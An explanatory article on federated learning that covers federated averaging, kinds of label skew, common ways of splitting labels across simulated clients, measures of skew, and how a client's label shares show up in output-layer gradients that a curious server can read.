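# Label splits in federated learning: how equal, random, single-class and missing-class clients change training and leakage

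## Federated learning with clients that hold different labels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with separate clients, such as phones, hospitals, banks or shops. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the trained copy to a server, which combines the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term and the algorithm that most later work builds on. They had in mind phones, which hold photos and typed text that people may not want to upload.

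Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide the field by client type. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, possibly billions of them, and the server typically selects 50 to 5,000 at a time. Google's Gboard keyboard is an early example. In cross-silo federated learning, between two and about a hundred organisations train a model together, such as hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient records or banks that want a joint fraud detector.

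In both settings, the clients rarely hold the same mix of labels. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, such as "pneumonia" for a chest scan or "running shoe" for a product photo. Differences in the mix affect how well the shared model trains and how much the server can infer about a client from what the client sends.

The clients in this section use the same features and the same list of possible labels, but each holds different samples. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement horizontal in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*. In the vertical arrangement, clients hold different features of the same people, and often only one client has the labels.

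### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds, and each round has five steps.

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the available clients.
2. The server sends each of them the current global model $\theta_t$, which is a long list of numerical parameters, along with instructions for training.
3. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ samples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of samples, computes the direction in which the prediction error on that batch falls fastest, moves the parameters a short step in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.
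4. The client returns its trained model $\theta_{t+1}^k$.
5. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the size of the client's dataset:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The original pseudo-code sums over all clients, although only the chosen ones have trained. The formula above follows *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) in counting only the chosen clients in $n$, so that the weights add up to one.

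A client's update is the model it returns minus the model it received, $\Delta_k = \theta_{t+1}^k - \theta_t$. Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old model gives the same new model as averaging the returned models. Suppose one parameter starts the round at 0.50. Client A, with 600 samples, returns 0.80, and client B, with 200 samples, returns 0.40. The average of the returned values, weighted by sample count, is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. The updates are +0.30 and −0.10, and their weighted average is +0.20, which also gives 0.70 when added to 0.50. Some papers subtract in the opposite order. For example, *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the returned model from the received one and calls the result a gradient, so its formulas have the opposite signs to those used here.

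How far a client's model moves depends on how long it trains. With $E$ passes over its data and batches of size $B$, a client takes $E n_k / B$ steps, so one with 600 samples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps before sending its model back to the server. If every client instead took a single step on all its data at once, the weighted average would equal one ordinary gradient step on the chosen clients' pooled data. McMahan and colleagues preferred many local steps because sending models over a phone's connection takes far more time than computing on the phone. They tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they split evenly at random among 100 clients. It reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while conventional training that communicated after every step would have needed 99,000. However, the extra local steps cause clients with different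 data to move towards different models, an effect known as client drift.

At the end of a round, the server has the model it sent out and the model each client returned, so it can compute every client's update to each parameter. It usually also knows the size of each client's dataset, which it needs for the averaging weights, although Ma, Gao and colleagues note in *Whispers of Data* (2025) that many schemes withhold the sizes for privacy. If the server also sets the training instructions, it knows the learning rate (the step size), the number of passes over the data and the batch size. The samples, their labels and the intermediate steps stay with the client.

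### The output layer, softmax and the loss

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends in an output layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features $h_1, \dots, h_L$. The output layer has one row of weights and usually one bias, a constant, for every class, and it gives each class $j$ a score called a logit. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), which concerns attacks on labels, has this standard form of the layer:

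$$q_j = \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{j,l}\,h_l + b_j$$

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_j$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{q_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{q_i}}$$

Classifiers are nearly always trained with the cross-entropy loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class $y$, or $-\ln p_y$, averaged over the batch. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

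Suppose a model sorts chest scans into normal, pneumonia and tumour, and a scan has just two features, $h = (1, 2)$.

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| Pneumonia | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Tumour | −0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The model gives "normal" the highest probability. If the scan shows a tumour, the loss is 2.41, which is worse than the 1.10 that a model would get by giving all three classes equal probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three would not change them. A class can therefore lose probability when the other logits rise, even if its own stays the same.

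Each class has its own weights and bias, so a client's update contains a separate block of changes for every class. Many of the effects on training and privacy described below depend on how the client's labels affect those blocks.

### I.i.d. data and the three kinds of skew

The simplest case for federated learning is independent and identically distributed data, or i.i.d. data: every client draws its samples independently from one common distribution. Avent and colleagues put this in terms of training. Each batch that a client uses should be statistically the same as a uniform random draw from all clients' data put together. McMahan and colleagues state the consequence for the loss. Write $F_k(\theta)$ for the average loss of a model on client $k$'s data and $f(\theta)$ for its average loss on everyone's data. If chance alone decides which samples client $k$ gets, then

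$$\mathbb{E}[F_k(\theta)] = f(\theta)$$

so each client's own loss is, on average, a fair stand-in for the loss the whole group wants to reduce. Without that condition $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad guide to $f$.

I.i.d. clients still differ a little in their label counts. A client that receives 600 random images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with roughly equal numbers of each, should get about 60 of every digit, but the count for a given digit will fall below 53 or above 67 about a third of the time. Label proportions vary more between small clients than between large ones.

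Data usually differ across real clients by more than chance, and researchers sort the differences into three main kinds. Let $x$ be the features of a sample, $y$ its label, and $P_k$ the distribution of client $k$'s data.

- **Label skew:** the class proportions $P_k(y)$ differ, while samples of a given class look the same everywhere. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which are common in Australia and elsewhere live mostly in zoos. Li and colleagues suggest that countries in the southern hemisphere may have more skin cancer patients because of the ozone hole. Shops differ in the same way, since a shop on the coast sells more swimwear than one in the mountains.
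- **Feature skew:** the inputs $P_k(x)$ differ, while the rule that links an input to its label is the same. People who write the same word use different strokes and slants.
- **Quantity skew:** some clients have far more samples than others.

Avent and colleagues also distinguish cases where the same label looks different from place to place, such as parked cars, which are covered in snow in some places, and cases where people label the same input differently because their tastes differ. They expect real federated data to mix all these effects.

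Label skew and feature skew are harder to separate than the list suggests. For example, pneumonia might look the same at two hospitals, with a certain shadow appearing on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without. In hospital A, 40% of the scans come from pneumonia patients, and in hospital B only 5% do. By Bayes' rule, a scan with the shadow has an 84% chance of showing pneumonia in A and a 30% chance in B. The shadow also appears on 38% of scans in A but only 13.5% in B. The difference in labels has therefore changed both the mix of inputs and the best prediction for the same input. A single model trained on equal numbers of scans from both hospitals would estimate about a 70% chance of pneumonia when the shadow is present, which is too low for A and too high for B. Pure feature skew does not create this conflict because one rule fits every client, so Avent and colleagues regard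 a single global model as a sensible goal there, at least in principle.

Quantity skew is the mildest of the three for training. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) does not treat it as a serious problem for client selection if the server knows how many samples each client has. Li and colleagues compared several training algorithms under different kinds of skew and found label skew harder than quantity skew. Ma and colleagues point out that dataset size affects how much the output layer changes, so a server trying to learn about a client from that change can misread it if it does not know the size.

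Label skew is also the most studied kind of non-IID data, according to *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 235 papers. Zhu and colleagues remark that "non-IID" in horizontal federated learning usually just means label skew. Researchers study it so often partly because few public datasets come from real federations, and anyone can divide an ordinary labelled dataset among simulated clients by class. Avent and colleagues listed how real clients differ as an open question, and researchers have largely used artificial splits instead.

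### The honest-but-curious server

The server in a FedAvg round can study the updates it receives. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must place some trust in the server. They argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that if the model's input is a list of the words a person has typed, and the update is the gradient on all of that person's data, the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the person typed. Avent and colleagues say that basic federated learning comes with no formal privacy guarantee.

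Most of the privacy work discussed here assumes an honest-but-curious server, which can read every message clients send but, unlike a malicious server, follows the protocol and does not tamper with training. Ma and colleagues assume that this server knows the task and the class names and sees the model the victim uploads in each round. It cannot change the averaging rule or access the client's data.

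Their server can also collect auxiliary data, meaning samples of the same classes from another source. This assumption is separate from the one about the server's honesty, and how easy it is to meet depends on the task. For example, photographs of common products are easier to find than labelled scans of a rare disease.

A malicious server can look much like a passive one. In *PPA*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe a server that chooses which clients' models to average to make the victim's preferences easier to infer, and that may send different users different models. They class this server as malicious, but from the outside it resembles an ordinary server that uses only some clients in each round. *Decaf* (2024) describes a fully passive attack, which leaves the models and the averaging unchanged. The victim cannot detect it, and the server can run it on stored updates after training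 has finished.

The honest-but-curious assumption is modest, which makes a successful attack under it more worrying, because the leak occurs while the system is running as designed. But attacks often need further assumptions. The attack by Nakarmi and colleagues uses a single client's updates over many rounds. That suits a group of hospitals, which are identifiable and usually take part in every round. It suits phones much less well, since Avent and colleagues expect a phone to join a given training task perhaps once and to have no lasting identifier. The assumption that the server can see a single client's updates also fails, in part or in full, where cryptography lets the server see only the sum of many updates.

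### Why label proportions are sensitive

Label distribution inference attacks estimate the share of each class in a client's data. They recover no images or patient records, so the harm may not be obvious. Nakarmi and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose updates reveal how many of its scans are tumour-positive and how many are normal. Ma and colleagues imagine a participant that learns how common a disease is at another institution, stockpiles the medicines for it and manipulates their price. For shops, the class shares show the sales mix. Zhou and colleagues note that a shopping mall's best and worst sellers would interest any competitor, and the other members of a cross-silo federation may well be competitors.

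Researchers offer these scenarios to motivate their attacks, and how serious they are depends on who the client is. A large hospital's disease rates describe thousands of people, and the hospital may publish similar figures anyway. A phone usually belongs to one person, so its class shares can themselves be personal information. For example, Zhou and colleagues consider a model trained on selfies, where the most frequent class is the owner's most common facial expression, and a recommendation system, where it is the kind of item the owner likes best.

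Clients with skewed labels can also leak more information. If every client held the same mix of classes, the server could learn little about any one client beyond the group average. But if all of a client's samples belong to one class, the server learns the label of every record that client holds once it identifies the class.

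## Ways of splitting labels across simulated clients

Li and colleagues prefer simulated splits to real federated data because a researcher can set the skew to any level, choose the number of clients and the amount of data, and compare the results with those of ordinary training on the same public dataset. They add that privacy rules make real federated datasets hard to get. They accept that a simulated split may miss patterns in real data.

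The splits below all divide the same example dataset among ten clients. It has 9,000 samples, 900 in each of ten classes, A to J. The Manhattan distance measures how skewed a client is. It adds up the absolute differences, across the ten classes, between each class's share of the client's data and its share of the whole dataset, which is 10% here. A client with the same mix as the dataset scores 0, and two mixes with no class in common are 2 apart.

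### Equal shares and shuffled samples

An equal split divides the samples of each class evenly among the clients. In the example, every client gets 90 samples of each class, and every distance is 0.

Shuffling gives each client only approximately equal class counts. McMahan and colleagues shuffled MNIST, ignoring the labels, and gave 600 images to each of 100 clients. In the example, a client that receives 900 shuffled samples might get 84, 97, 90, 79, 101, 88, 93, 85, 99 and 84 from classes A to J, a distance of 0.07. Over many shuffles, the distance averages about 0.08 for a client with 900 samples and about 0.25 for one with 90.

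The word "random" is ambiguous in this literature. Shuffling samples at random produces i.i.d. clients, but Nakarmi and colleagues use "random distribution" for a split that assigns classes at random, so clients differ. From here on, a "random" split has random class proportions, and a "shuffled" split is i.i.d.

### A fixed number of classes per client

The best-known skewed split comes from the first paper on federated averaging. McMahan and colleagues wanted to see whether their algorithm would break on very uneven data, and they used what later papers call the shard method:

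1. Sort the dataset by label.
2. Cut the sorted list into equal pieces, called shards. They cut MNIST's 60,000 images into 200 shards of 300.
3. Give each client the same number of shards at random. Each of their 100 clients got two.

Most clients end up with two digits. Each digit fills about 20 of the 200 shards, so roughly one client in ten draws two shards of the same digit. A shard that falls on the boundary between two digits contains both.

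Li and colleagues set the number of classes directly and write the rule as "#C = k":

1. Give each client k different classes at random.
2. Divide each class's samples at random, in equal parts, among the clients that own the class.

Under this rule, every client has exactly k classes, but client sizes vary because some classes have more owners than others. The rule can also leave a class with no owner. If ten clients each pick two of ten classes at random, any given class has an 11% chance of going unpicked, so a careful implementation checks for this.

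The number of classes per client can also be random. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how researchers simulate federated data, lists random-class subsets among the current methods. The last column of the table shows one version, in which each client draws a number from one to ten and then draws that many classes. The clients that hold a class split its samples equally, as under "#C = k".

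| Client | Two shards | #C = 2 | Random number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D 450, H 450 | A 300, F 450 | B, E, G 225 each |
| 2 | A 450, F 450 | C 450, D 225 | A, C, F, H, I, J 225 each, D 180 |
| 3 | I 900 | A 300, H 450 | D 180 |
| 4 | B 450, G 450 | B 450, J 450 | A, B, F, I, J 225 each |
| 5 | C 450, J 450 | D 225, G 900 | C, G 225 each |
| 6 | A 450, E 450 | A 300, E 900 | B, C, E, G, H, I, J 225 each, D 180 |
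| 7 | D 450, H 450 | F 450, I 900 | A, F, H 225 each |
| 8 | B 450, F 450 | D 225, J 450 | E, I, J 225 each, D 180 |
| 9 | C 450, G 450 | B 450, H 450 | A, B, C, E, F, G 225 each |
| 10 | E 450, J 450 | C 450, D 225 | H 225, D 180 |

Every client with two classes has a distance of 1.6, and client 3, which drew both shards of class I, has a distance of 1.8. In the last column, the distances range from 0.4 for client 6, which lacks only two classes, to 1.8 for client 3. Their average is 1.18, about fifteen times the 0.08 that shuffling gave, though a paper might call both splits random.

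### Single-class, missing-class and dominant-class clients

In a single-class split, each client holds samples of one class only. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, sorted their datasets by class and gave each of ten clients one class. If there are more clients than classes, some clients share a class. The term "pathological" can mislead because Jimenez and colleagues reserve it for this split, while McMahan and colleagues used it for their clients with two digits.

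In a missing-class split, the researcher chooses which classes each client will lack, then divides each class among the clients that can hold it. Nakarmi and colleagues describe the split only as some classes being absent from certain clients, so the number of absent classes and affected clients can vary. Every client with two shards is also missing eight classes, but the term usually refers to clients that hold most of the classes.

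In a dominant-class split, each client holds some samples from every class but many more from one. *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning* (Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues, 2025) assigns p% of each class's samples to the clients where that class dominates and spreads the rest evenly over the other clients. Its experiments used p values of 60 and 80, with one, five or ten clients per dominant class.

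In the example, class A belongs to client 1, class B to client 2, and so on. The table shows how many samples each client holds of its own class and of each of the other nine classes.

| Split | Own class | Each other class | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Missing class | 0 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Dominant class, 80% | 720 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Single class | 900 | 0 | 1.8 |

Every client in this table has 900 samples, and the split uses every sample exactly once. Zhao and colleagues built splits with intermediate skew that also have both properties. They chose ten class shares for the first client, shifted the shares by one class for the second, and repeated this until all ten clients had data.

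Jimenez and colleagues also describe a "percentage of non-IID-ness" method. At 20%, the researcher splits a fifth of the dataset among clients by label and the rest at random. If the split by label gives each client one class, this method also gives each client a dominant class.

### Dirichlet proportions

All these methods set the skew by hand. The most popular method draws it from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive shares that add up to 1. To draw such a list for ten clients, a program draws ten independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter $\beta$ and divides each by their sum. On average every share is 10%, and the parameter controls how far the shares scatter. For a list of $n$ shares, the variance of each is

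$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{n\beta+1}$$

With ten shares and $\beta$ = 100, the standard deviation of each share is about one percentage point, so all shares are close to 10%. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 12 points, which is more than the average share.

Papers apply this in two ways. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the per-class version. NIID-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, also uses it. For each class, the researcher draws a list of shares, one per client, and divides the class's samples accordingly. The table shows one such draw with $\beta$ = 0.5.

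| Client | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 75 | 51 | 416 | 169 | 2 | 113 | 201 | 43 | 1,089 |
| 2 | 4 | 47 | 19 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 29 | 147 | 2 | 20 | 303 |
| 3 | 304 | 36 | 242 | 1 | 0 | 155 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 4 | 854 |
| 4 | 85 | 25 | 96 | 129 | 79 | 206 | 82 | 371 | 0 | 186 | 1,259 |
| 5 | 20 | 229 | 1 | 63 | 20 | 45 | 456 | 28 | 338 | 133 | 1,333 |
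| 6 | 252 | 67 | 47 | 0 | 37 | 16 | 53 | 90 | 211 | 28 | 801 |
| 7 | 154 | 19 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 169 | 75 | 4 | 7 | 172 | 629 |
| 8 | 17 | 289 | 358 | 58 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 766 |
| 9 | 24 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 86 | 19 | 77 | 58 | 89 | 396 |
| 10 | 37 | 163 | 25 | 580 | 299 | 37 | 135 | 0 | 69 | 225 | 1,570 |

The class totals are all 900, but client 10 has five times as much data as client 2, so the per-class version always mixes label skew with quantity skew. The distances range from 0.62 for client 4 to 1.29 for client 8 and average 0.90.

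In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) instead draw a separate set of class shares for each client, then give each client a fixed number of samples in those proportions. They gave each of 100 clients 500 images from CIFAR-10. This method keeps client sizes equal, but the class totals no longer match the dataset. If the table's rows were classes and its columns were clients, every client would hold 900 samples, but one class would need 1,570 when only 900 exist. A program then has to reuse samples, leave some out or adjust some of the mixes.

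The parameter also means different things in the two versions. Hsu and colleagues draw from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \mathbf{p})$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of overall class shares. With ten equal classes, each entry of $\alpha\mathbf{p}$ is $\alpha/10$, so $\alpha = 5$ in their version spreads the shares the same amount as 0.5 in the per-class version. Two papers that both report 0.5 may therefore have used very different amounts of skew.

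A small parameter produces missing classes without anyone choosing them. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, Hsu and colleagues note, each client ends up with a single class. Between the extremes, some shares are so small that they amount to less than one sample. For ten classes, each share follows a beta distribution, so formulas give both the expected distance and the chance that a class receives less than one of a client's 900 samples:

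| Parameter per share | Same setting in the form $\alpha\mathbf{p}$ | Expected Manhattan distance | Chance of less than one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 84% |

At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, a typical client lacks about half the classes, so a split with a small parameter is also a missing-class split, with a different number of missing classes at each client. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) saw this in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* when they divided CIFAR-10 among 30 clients. At a parameter of 1,000, every client had an even mix of all ten classes, and at 0.03 some clients lacked certain classes.

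### Distances between label mixes

Let $q_j$ be the share of class $j$ in one mix and $p_j$ its share in another. Later results use four measures to compare them. The Manhattan distance, also called the L1 distance, is

$$D(q,p) = \sum_j |q_j - p_j|$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each mix with their average, $m = (q+p)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(q,p) = \tfrac12\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}$$

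Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a term with a zero share in front counts as zero. A direct Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$ becomes infinite when $q$ lacks a class that $p$ contains, which happens often in skewed splits. The average $m$ includes every class found in $p$ or $q$, so both sums stay finite. The result lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms, but its maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so two papers can report different values for the same pair of mixes.

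The Hellinger distance works with square roots and also lies between 0 and 1:

$$H(q,p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\sqrt{q_j}-\sqrt{p_j}\right)^2}$$

Cosine similarity treats the two mixes as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with no class in common, so unlike the distances it rises as the mixes become more alike:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{\sum_j q_j p_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

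The table compares several kinds of client with a balanced mix of ten classes. The Jensen–Shannon values use base 2.

| Client holds | Manhattan | Jensen–Shannon | Hellinger | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine classes equally | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 80% one class, the rest spread evenly | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Two classes equally | 1.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
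| One class | 1.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The measures do not always rank clients in the same order of skew. Cosine similarity places the client with 80% of its data in one class further from the balanced mix than the client with two classes, while the other three measures place it closer. Cosine similarity is sensitive to one very large share, whereas the Manhattan distance depends on how much of the data would have to change class to match the balanced mix.

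The Hellinger distance also depends on which label mix a client is compared with. A single-class client is 0.83 from the balanced mix, but two single-class clients with different classes are 1 apart. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and their co-authors define the distance between two clients, and their most skewed split reaches 0.9. The benchmark *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (May 2026) uses a Dirichlet parameter that gives a Hellinger distance of at least 0.5, a threshold previously suggested for a noticeable effect.

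### One number for skew and for the error of an equal guess

The Manhattan distances in the tables above follow a simple formula. Suppose a dataset has $C$ classes of equal size and a client holds $c$ of them in equal amounts. Each class it holds has a share of $1/c$ instead of $1/C$, and each class it lacks has a share of 0 instead of $1/C$. The distance from the overall mix is therefore

$$D = c\left(\frac1c-\frac1C\right) + (C-c)\,\frac1C = 2\left(1-\frac{c}{C}\right)$$

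This gives 0 when the client holds every class, $2/C$ when it lacks one, and $2(1-1/C)$ when it holds only one. For ten classes, these values are 0, 0.2 and 1.8.

The distance stays the same when a client holds unequal amounts of its classes, as long as each one makes up at least $1/C$ of its data. This is why the uneven pairs under "#C = 2" all have a distance of 1.6. If a class the client holds falls below that share, the distance is larger, so the formula gives the smallest possible distance for a client with $c$ classes.

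The number of classes changes how severe a split is. In a dataset with three classes, such as PubMed, a set of scientific papers that Nakarmi and colleagues use, a client missing one class is at an L1 distance of 0.67 from the balanced mix, and a client holding only one class is at 1.33. With 100 classes, the distances are 0.02 and 1.98. Results for missing-class clients on a three-class dataset are therefore weak evidence about missing-class clients on a 100-class dataset.

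Zhao and colleagues used this number to measure skew and called it the earth mover's distance. That name usually refers to the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. If all classes are one unit apart, this is the fraction of data that has to move, which is half the Manhattan distance. A single-class client would then score 0.9, because nine tenths of its data would have to change class. Zhao and colleagues did not halve the sum. Neither did *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020), which averaged it over clients, weighted by client size. Other papers may use the name for the halved version or, as *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes, for the distance between two clients.

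Zhao and colleagues tested eight levels from 0 to 1.8, set at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90, 98 and 100% of the maximum. A client reaches a given level if that percentage of its data comes from one class and the rest is an even mix of all ten.

The same number also measures how hard a client's labels are to guess. If an attacker knows nothing about a client and guesses equal shares for all $C$ classes, its error is the sum of $|q_j - 1/C|$ over the classes. For a balanced dataset, this error equals the client's skew. With ten classes, it is 0 on an equal split, 0.2 on a missing-class split and 1.8 on a single-class split.

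Guessing that every class has an equal share is a useful baseline for label distribution inference. On equal clients, this guess is right without access to any updates, so an attack with an error of 0.2 does worse. The same error on single-class clients would be strong evidence of a leak. Nakarmi and colleagues compare their attack with random guesses drawn from a normal distribution. On equal clients, those guesses have errors between 0.32 and 0.49 across their four datasets, so they are much easier to beat than the equal guess.

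If the dataset itself is unbalanced, a client's skew is the distance between its label mix and the overall mix, which differs from the error of guessing that every class is equally common. A server that knows the overall mix would do better, on average, to guess that mix.

### Real federations and the popularity of each split

Li and colleagues studied how labels differ between real clients using Criteo, a dataset of display advertisements that records whether people clicked on them. They treated each user as a client and counted the labels of ten users. The users differed in how often they clicked and in how many advertisements they had seen, so the data had both label skew and quantity skew.

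Other datasets already contain a natural client for each sample:

- The handwriting dataset EMNIST records the writer of each character. Li and colleagues divided the writers at random among ten clients to create feature skew.
- CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, splits by the person in the picture.
- McMahan and colleagues made a client of every speaking role with at least two lines in Shakespeare's plays, 1,146 in all. They also grouped ten million social media posts by author, which gave more than 500,000 clients.
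- Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, splits by user account.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* names LEAF and OARF as benchmark collections with datasets of this kind. But a natural split does not always have skewed labels. In the Shakespeare task, the label is the next character in a line, and most roles probably use letters in similar proportions.

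The 2020 paper by Hsu and colleagues has the clearest measurements of real label skew. Its iNaturalist-User-120k dataset contains 120,300 photographs of 1,203 species by 9,275 contributors to a nature website, and its Landmarks-User-160k dataset contains 164,172 photographs of 2,028 landmarks by 1,262 people. The average Manhattan distance between one person's label mix and the overall mix is 1.83 in the first and 1.94 in the second, more than a single-class client can reach with ten equally common classes.

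However, these values do not show that real people are more specialised than single-class clients. The average iNaturalist contributor has 13 photographs, covering at most 13 species. By the formula above, the contributor's distance from the overall mix is then at least 1.98, even if the photographs were picked at random. The weighted average is lower because people with many photographs count for more. With so many classes and so few samples per client, a large distance is unavoidable and cannot be compared directly with a distance on ten classes.

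Hsu and colleagues also split the iNaturalist photographs by place. They divided the map into squares and kept splitting into four any square that held more than a set number of photographs. Depending on that number, they got between 11 and 3,606 clients. Species that live in the same region tend to turn up at the same clients under this split. The shard method and the Dirichlet distribution don't produce this kind of skew because they treat all classes as interchangeable, so a client that has one desert plant species is no more likely to have another.

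Most research still uses simulated splits. Jimenez and colleagues surveyed 235 papers and found Dirichlet splits in 27%, shards in 20% and the percentage-of-non-IID method in 7%. None of the methods they found controls two or more kinds of skew at once. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* describes splits by class as stress tests that complement Dirichlet baselines, and recommends more realistic tests that keep the original boundaries between users or sites.

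The Dirichlet method was still the dominant one in November 2026, according to *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026), which notes that it varies only the class proportions and needs a single class label for every sample. Training texts for language models often have no such label. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* split multiple-choice medical questions among five simulated institutions, using the letter of the correct answer as the label. One institution may therefore hold more questions with the answer A and another more with the answer C, a difference unrelated to which patients a hospital treats.

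## How a client's labels act on the output layer

A client's labels change the output layer class by class. In the first step of training, the gradient of class $j$'s bias is exactly the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on the client's data, minus the share of class $j$ in those data.

### The gradient of the biases and weights

Take one sample whose correct class is $y$. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

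$$-\ln p_y = -q_y + \ln\sum_i e^{q_i}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit $q_j$ is $p_j$. The derivative of the first term is $-[y=j]$, where $[y=j]$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to $q_j$ is therefore $p_j - [y=j]$.

The bias $b_j$ enters the logit as a plain addition, so it has the same derivative. The weight $W_{j,l}$ multiplies the feature $h_l$, so its derivative is the same difference times $h_l$. Averaging over the client's $n$ samples gives

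$$g_{b_j} = \bar p_j - s_j, \qquad g_{W_j} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_{ij}-[y_i=j]\right)h_i$$

Here $\bar p_j$ is the mean predicted probability of class $j$ and $s_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the client's data. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step on all the data with learning rate $\eta$ changes the bias by

$$\Delta b_j = \eta\,(s_j-\bar p_j)$$

A class's bias rises if the class is more common in the client's data than in the model's predictions, and falls if it is less common. The class shares in the data and the model's predicted probabilities each add up to 1, so the bias changes across all classes add up to zero.

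In the chest scan example, the model gave a tumour scan the probabilities 0.665 for normal, 0.245 for pneumonia and 0.090 for tumour. The bias gradient is therefore (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). The features were (1, 2), so the weight gradient for the tumour row is (−0.910, −1.820). After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the tumour logit rises from 0 to 0.55 and the normal logit falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Updating the output layer alone raises the probability of tumour from 9% to 19%.

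### Four classes and an untrained model

Suppose an untrained model sorts inputs into classes A to D and gives each class a probability of 1/4 on every sample. The gradient for each class's bias is then 1/4 minus that class's share of the labels.

| Client | Shares of A, B, C, D | Gradient of the biases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Single class | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
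| Missing class | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | −0.25, 0, 0, 0.25 |
| Dominant class | 5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | −0.375, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 |

Subtracting each gradient entry from 1/4 gives the client's label shares exactly. For the dominant-class client, 0.25 − (−0.375) = 0.625 and 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The server does not receive the gradient, but if the client takes one plain step, the update is the gradient times −η. The server usually knows η, so it can divide the update by −η to recover the gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested this on the output layer of an image classifier, and the recovered gradient matched the client's actual gradient with no measurable error.

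The signs alone carry less information. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, pointed out that for a single sample the correct class has a negative gradient and every other class a positive one, so the sign reveals the label. The same holds for a single-class client. With mixed labels, a negative entry still proves that the class is present, because $\bar p_j - s_j$ can only be negative if $s_j$ is above zero. A positive entry doesn't show whether the class is present. In the table, class D has a positive entry for both the missing-class client, which has no D samples, and the dominant-class client, which has some.

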